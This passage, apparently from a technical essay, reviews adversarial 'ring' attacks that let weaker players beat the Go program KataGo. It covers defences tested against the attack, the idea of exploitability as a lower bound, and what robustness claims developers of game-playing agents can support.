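| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helps, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and few users would wait that long. With only 50 games, the last figure could be off by about 12 points either way.

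The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues had conjectured that such cycles are rare among the strongest strategies. But the adversary is a weak player, and its success against KataGo does not fit the layered picture, in which strong strategies beat all weaker ones.

People can also use the attack without help from a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other Go programs. The adversary itself rarely beat two other superhuman programs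 that it had never trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. Training generally reduces errors in proportion to how often self-play visits a position, but an opponent looks for the positions where the error is largest. Tree search can't be relied on to correct such an error because it evaluates positions with the same network. A longer search helps mainly when it reaches the capture itself.

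### Three defences

The attack might have exploited a single gap that more training would close. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways of closing it and attacked each defended program with newly trained adversaries.

As a defence, KataGo's developers had already begun in December 2022 to start 0.08 per cent of self-play games from hand-made positions in which the ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences. In the first, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table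 gives the win rates of the new adversaries.

| Defended program | Adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
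| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each new version of KataGo in the nine rounds usually beat every adversary it had faced, and the separately trained adversary nearly always lost to the final version at 4,096 visits. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or different stones inside. A human player finds all of them about equally easy to answer, but KataGo had trained on many examples without learning the general rule.

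The attacks also took far less computation than the defenders' training. The adversary that won 91 per cent of its games used 6 per cent as much computation as its target, and the one that won 81 per cent used less than 5 per cent. In the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient ways of finding attacks would allow a much broader defence.

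*ResTNet* (2024), which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, reported that its design significantly lowered the ring adversary's average success rate from 70.44 per cent. The test used an existing attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is easy compared with finding a new one.

Since the vision transformer failed in the same way, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent that trains only against itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They do not rule out a general weakness of deep learning. Training a Go program against a varied population, or with the method behind DeepNash, would help distinguish the two explanations. Both teams propose this, but neither did it.

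### What a measurement of exploitability proves

Exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents, so any one opponent's result gives a lower bound on it. The ring adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, an average result of 0.946 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A perfect player would break even over both colours, so if the adversary took each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

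An attacker's failure to beat a policy does not show that the policy is hard to exploit. An attacker that averages 0 shows only that exploitability is at least 0, which is true of every policy. In Wang and colleagues' work, the ring adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits against a version of KataGo trained on hand-made positions. Statistically, that puts this adversary's true win rate below about 6 per cent, but it does not limit the win rate of other adversaries. After further training, the same adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

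Attacks can also fail because the attacker is weak. *GPT-Red* (2026), in which language models learn to attack and defend by self-play, found that attackers facing a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. To better estimate how exploitable a policy is, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) freezes it, trains three opponents against it by different methods, and reports the strongest result, while noting that this is still a lower bound. *GARIP* warns that a passive policy can also look safe, because an opponent may gain little in a game where nothing happens.

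A certificate requires an exact best response, which must account for every situation the opponent could create. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes one by linear programming for small games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues computed exact best responses in games with up to 27 million information states. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for an exact computation, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trains an opponent as a substitute and checks the method in small games, where the exact answer is available.

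With three or more players, measuring how much a single opponent can gain can be misleading. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker by training one opponent against two frozen copies of it. The opponent gained about 1.0 per round against an early version and less against versions trained for longer. The same test would give all-left a perfect score in the left-or-right game above, because no player can gain alone, although two players acting together could take 2 per round from the third. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes a related problem in a seven-player board game. Agents could seem hard to exploit without being strong if they all played agreed moves and united against anyone who departed from them.

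### Objections

Developers normally freeze a system's weights before release, which stops any cycling that occurred during training. But the last policy can be exploitable even when the average over training is safe, and once frozen it stays exploitable for as long as it is in use. Freezing also helps the attacker, who then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. A developer who relies on frozen weights is therefore no longer basing the safety argument on the training method, and must show that those particular weights are safe.

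Another reply is that practical strength is enough, and KataGo has it. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The Korean press considered this a notable achievement, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. By contrast, the expert who had learned the ring attack gave an earlier KataGo nine stones and still won. For someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, results like Shin's matter more. But accepting this reply means giving up a guarantee against anyone and claiming only that the system is strong against opponents like those it has already faced.

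Worst-case opponents may also be rare. The best evidence is that many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo from 2019 until the attack appeared in 2022, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in that time. If one opponent in a hundred used the attack, KataGo would lose about one extra game in a hundred. But once the attack was public, other people learned it and used it on several programs. How often such opponents appear depends on what they can gain and what others have published, neither of which is a property of the trained system. Relying on their rarity leaves the weakness in place and assumes that few people will look for it, which is a safer assumption in a hobby than in trading.

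### Claims that can be defended

When a game is too large to compute an exact best response, a developer can still report how much computation an attack takes. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by the computation needed to train a winning adversary. Such figures are useful for comparing defences, but known attacks give only an upper bound on the computation needed, and a guarantee requires a lower bound. Exploitability has a similar problem, since known attacks give only a lower bound and a guarantee requires an upper one.

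Outside two-player zero-sum games, an agent can still have a guaranteed minimum payoff against any opponents, but ordinary self-play does not aim for this. To get this guarantee, the designer can train the agent against a single opponent that controls all the other players and tries only to lower the agent's payoff. This is a two-player zero-sum game, and its solution secures the agent's maximin value, the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do. In the three-player game above, that value is −1.

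| Class of game | Claim a developer can defend | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum, small | Under these rules, no opponent can push the policy's average more than ε below the minimax value | Exact exploitability of the frozen policy |
| Two-player zero-sum, large | The policy beat these opponents at these rates, and the best attacker found within this budget gained this much | Matches and newly trained attackers |
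| Common-payoff | With the teammates it trained with, the team earns this much | Tests of the frozen team, repeated for any new teammate |
| Potential games with selfish agents | No agent gains more than ε by changing its policy alone | Exact best responses, or a convergence theorem whose conditions the training met |
| General-sum, or three or more players, after ordinary self-play | With these partners, the agent earned this much, and a search found no better policy for any one agent | Frozen partners and a stated search budget |
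| General-sum, or three or more players, after worst-case training | Whatever the others do, the agent averages at least its maximin value, less ε | An exact best response by all the others acting together |
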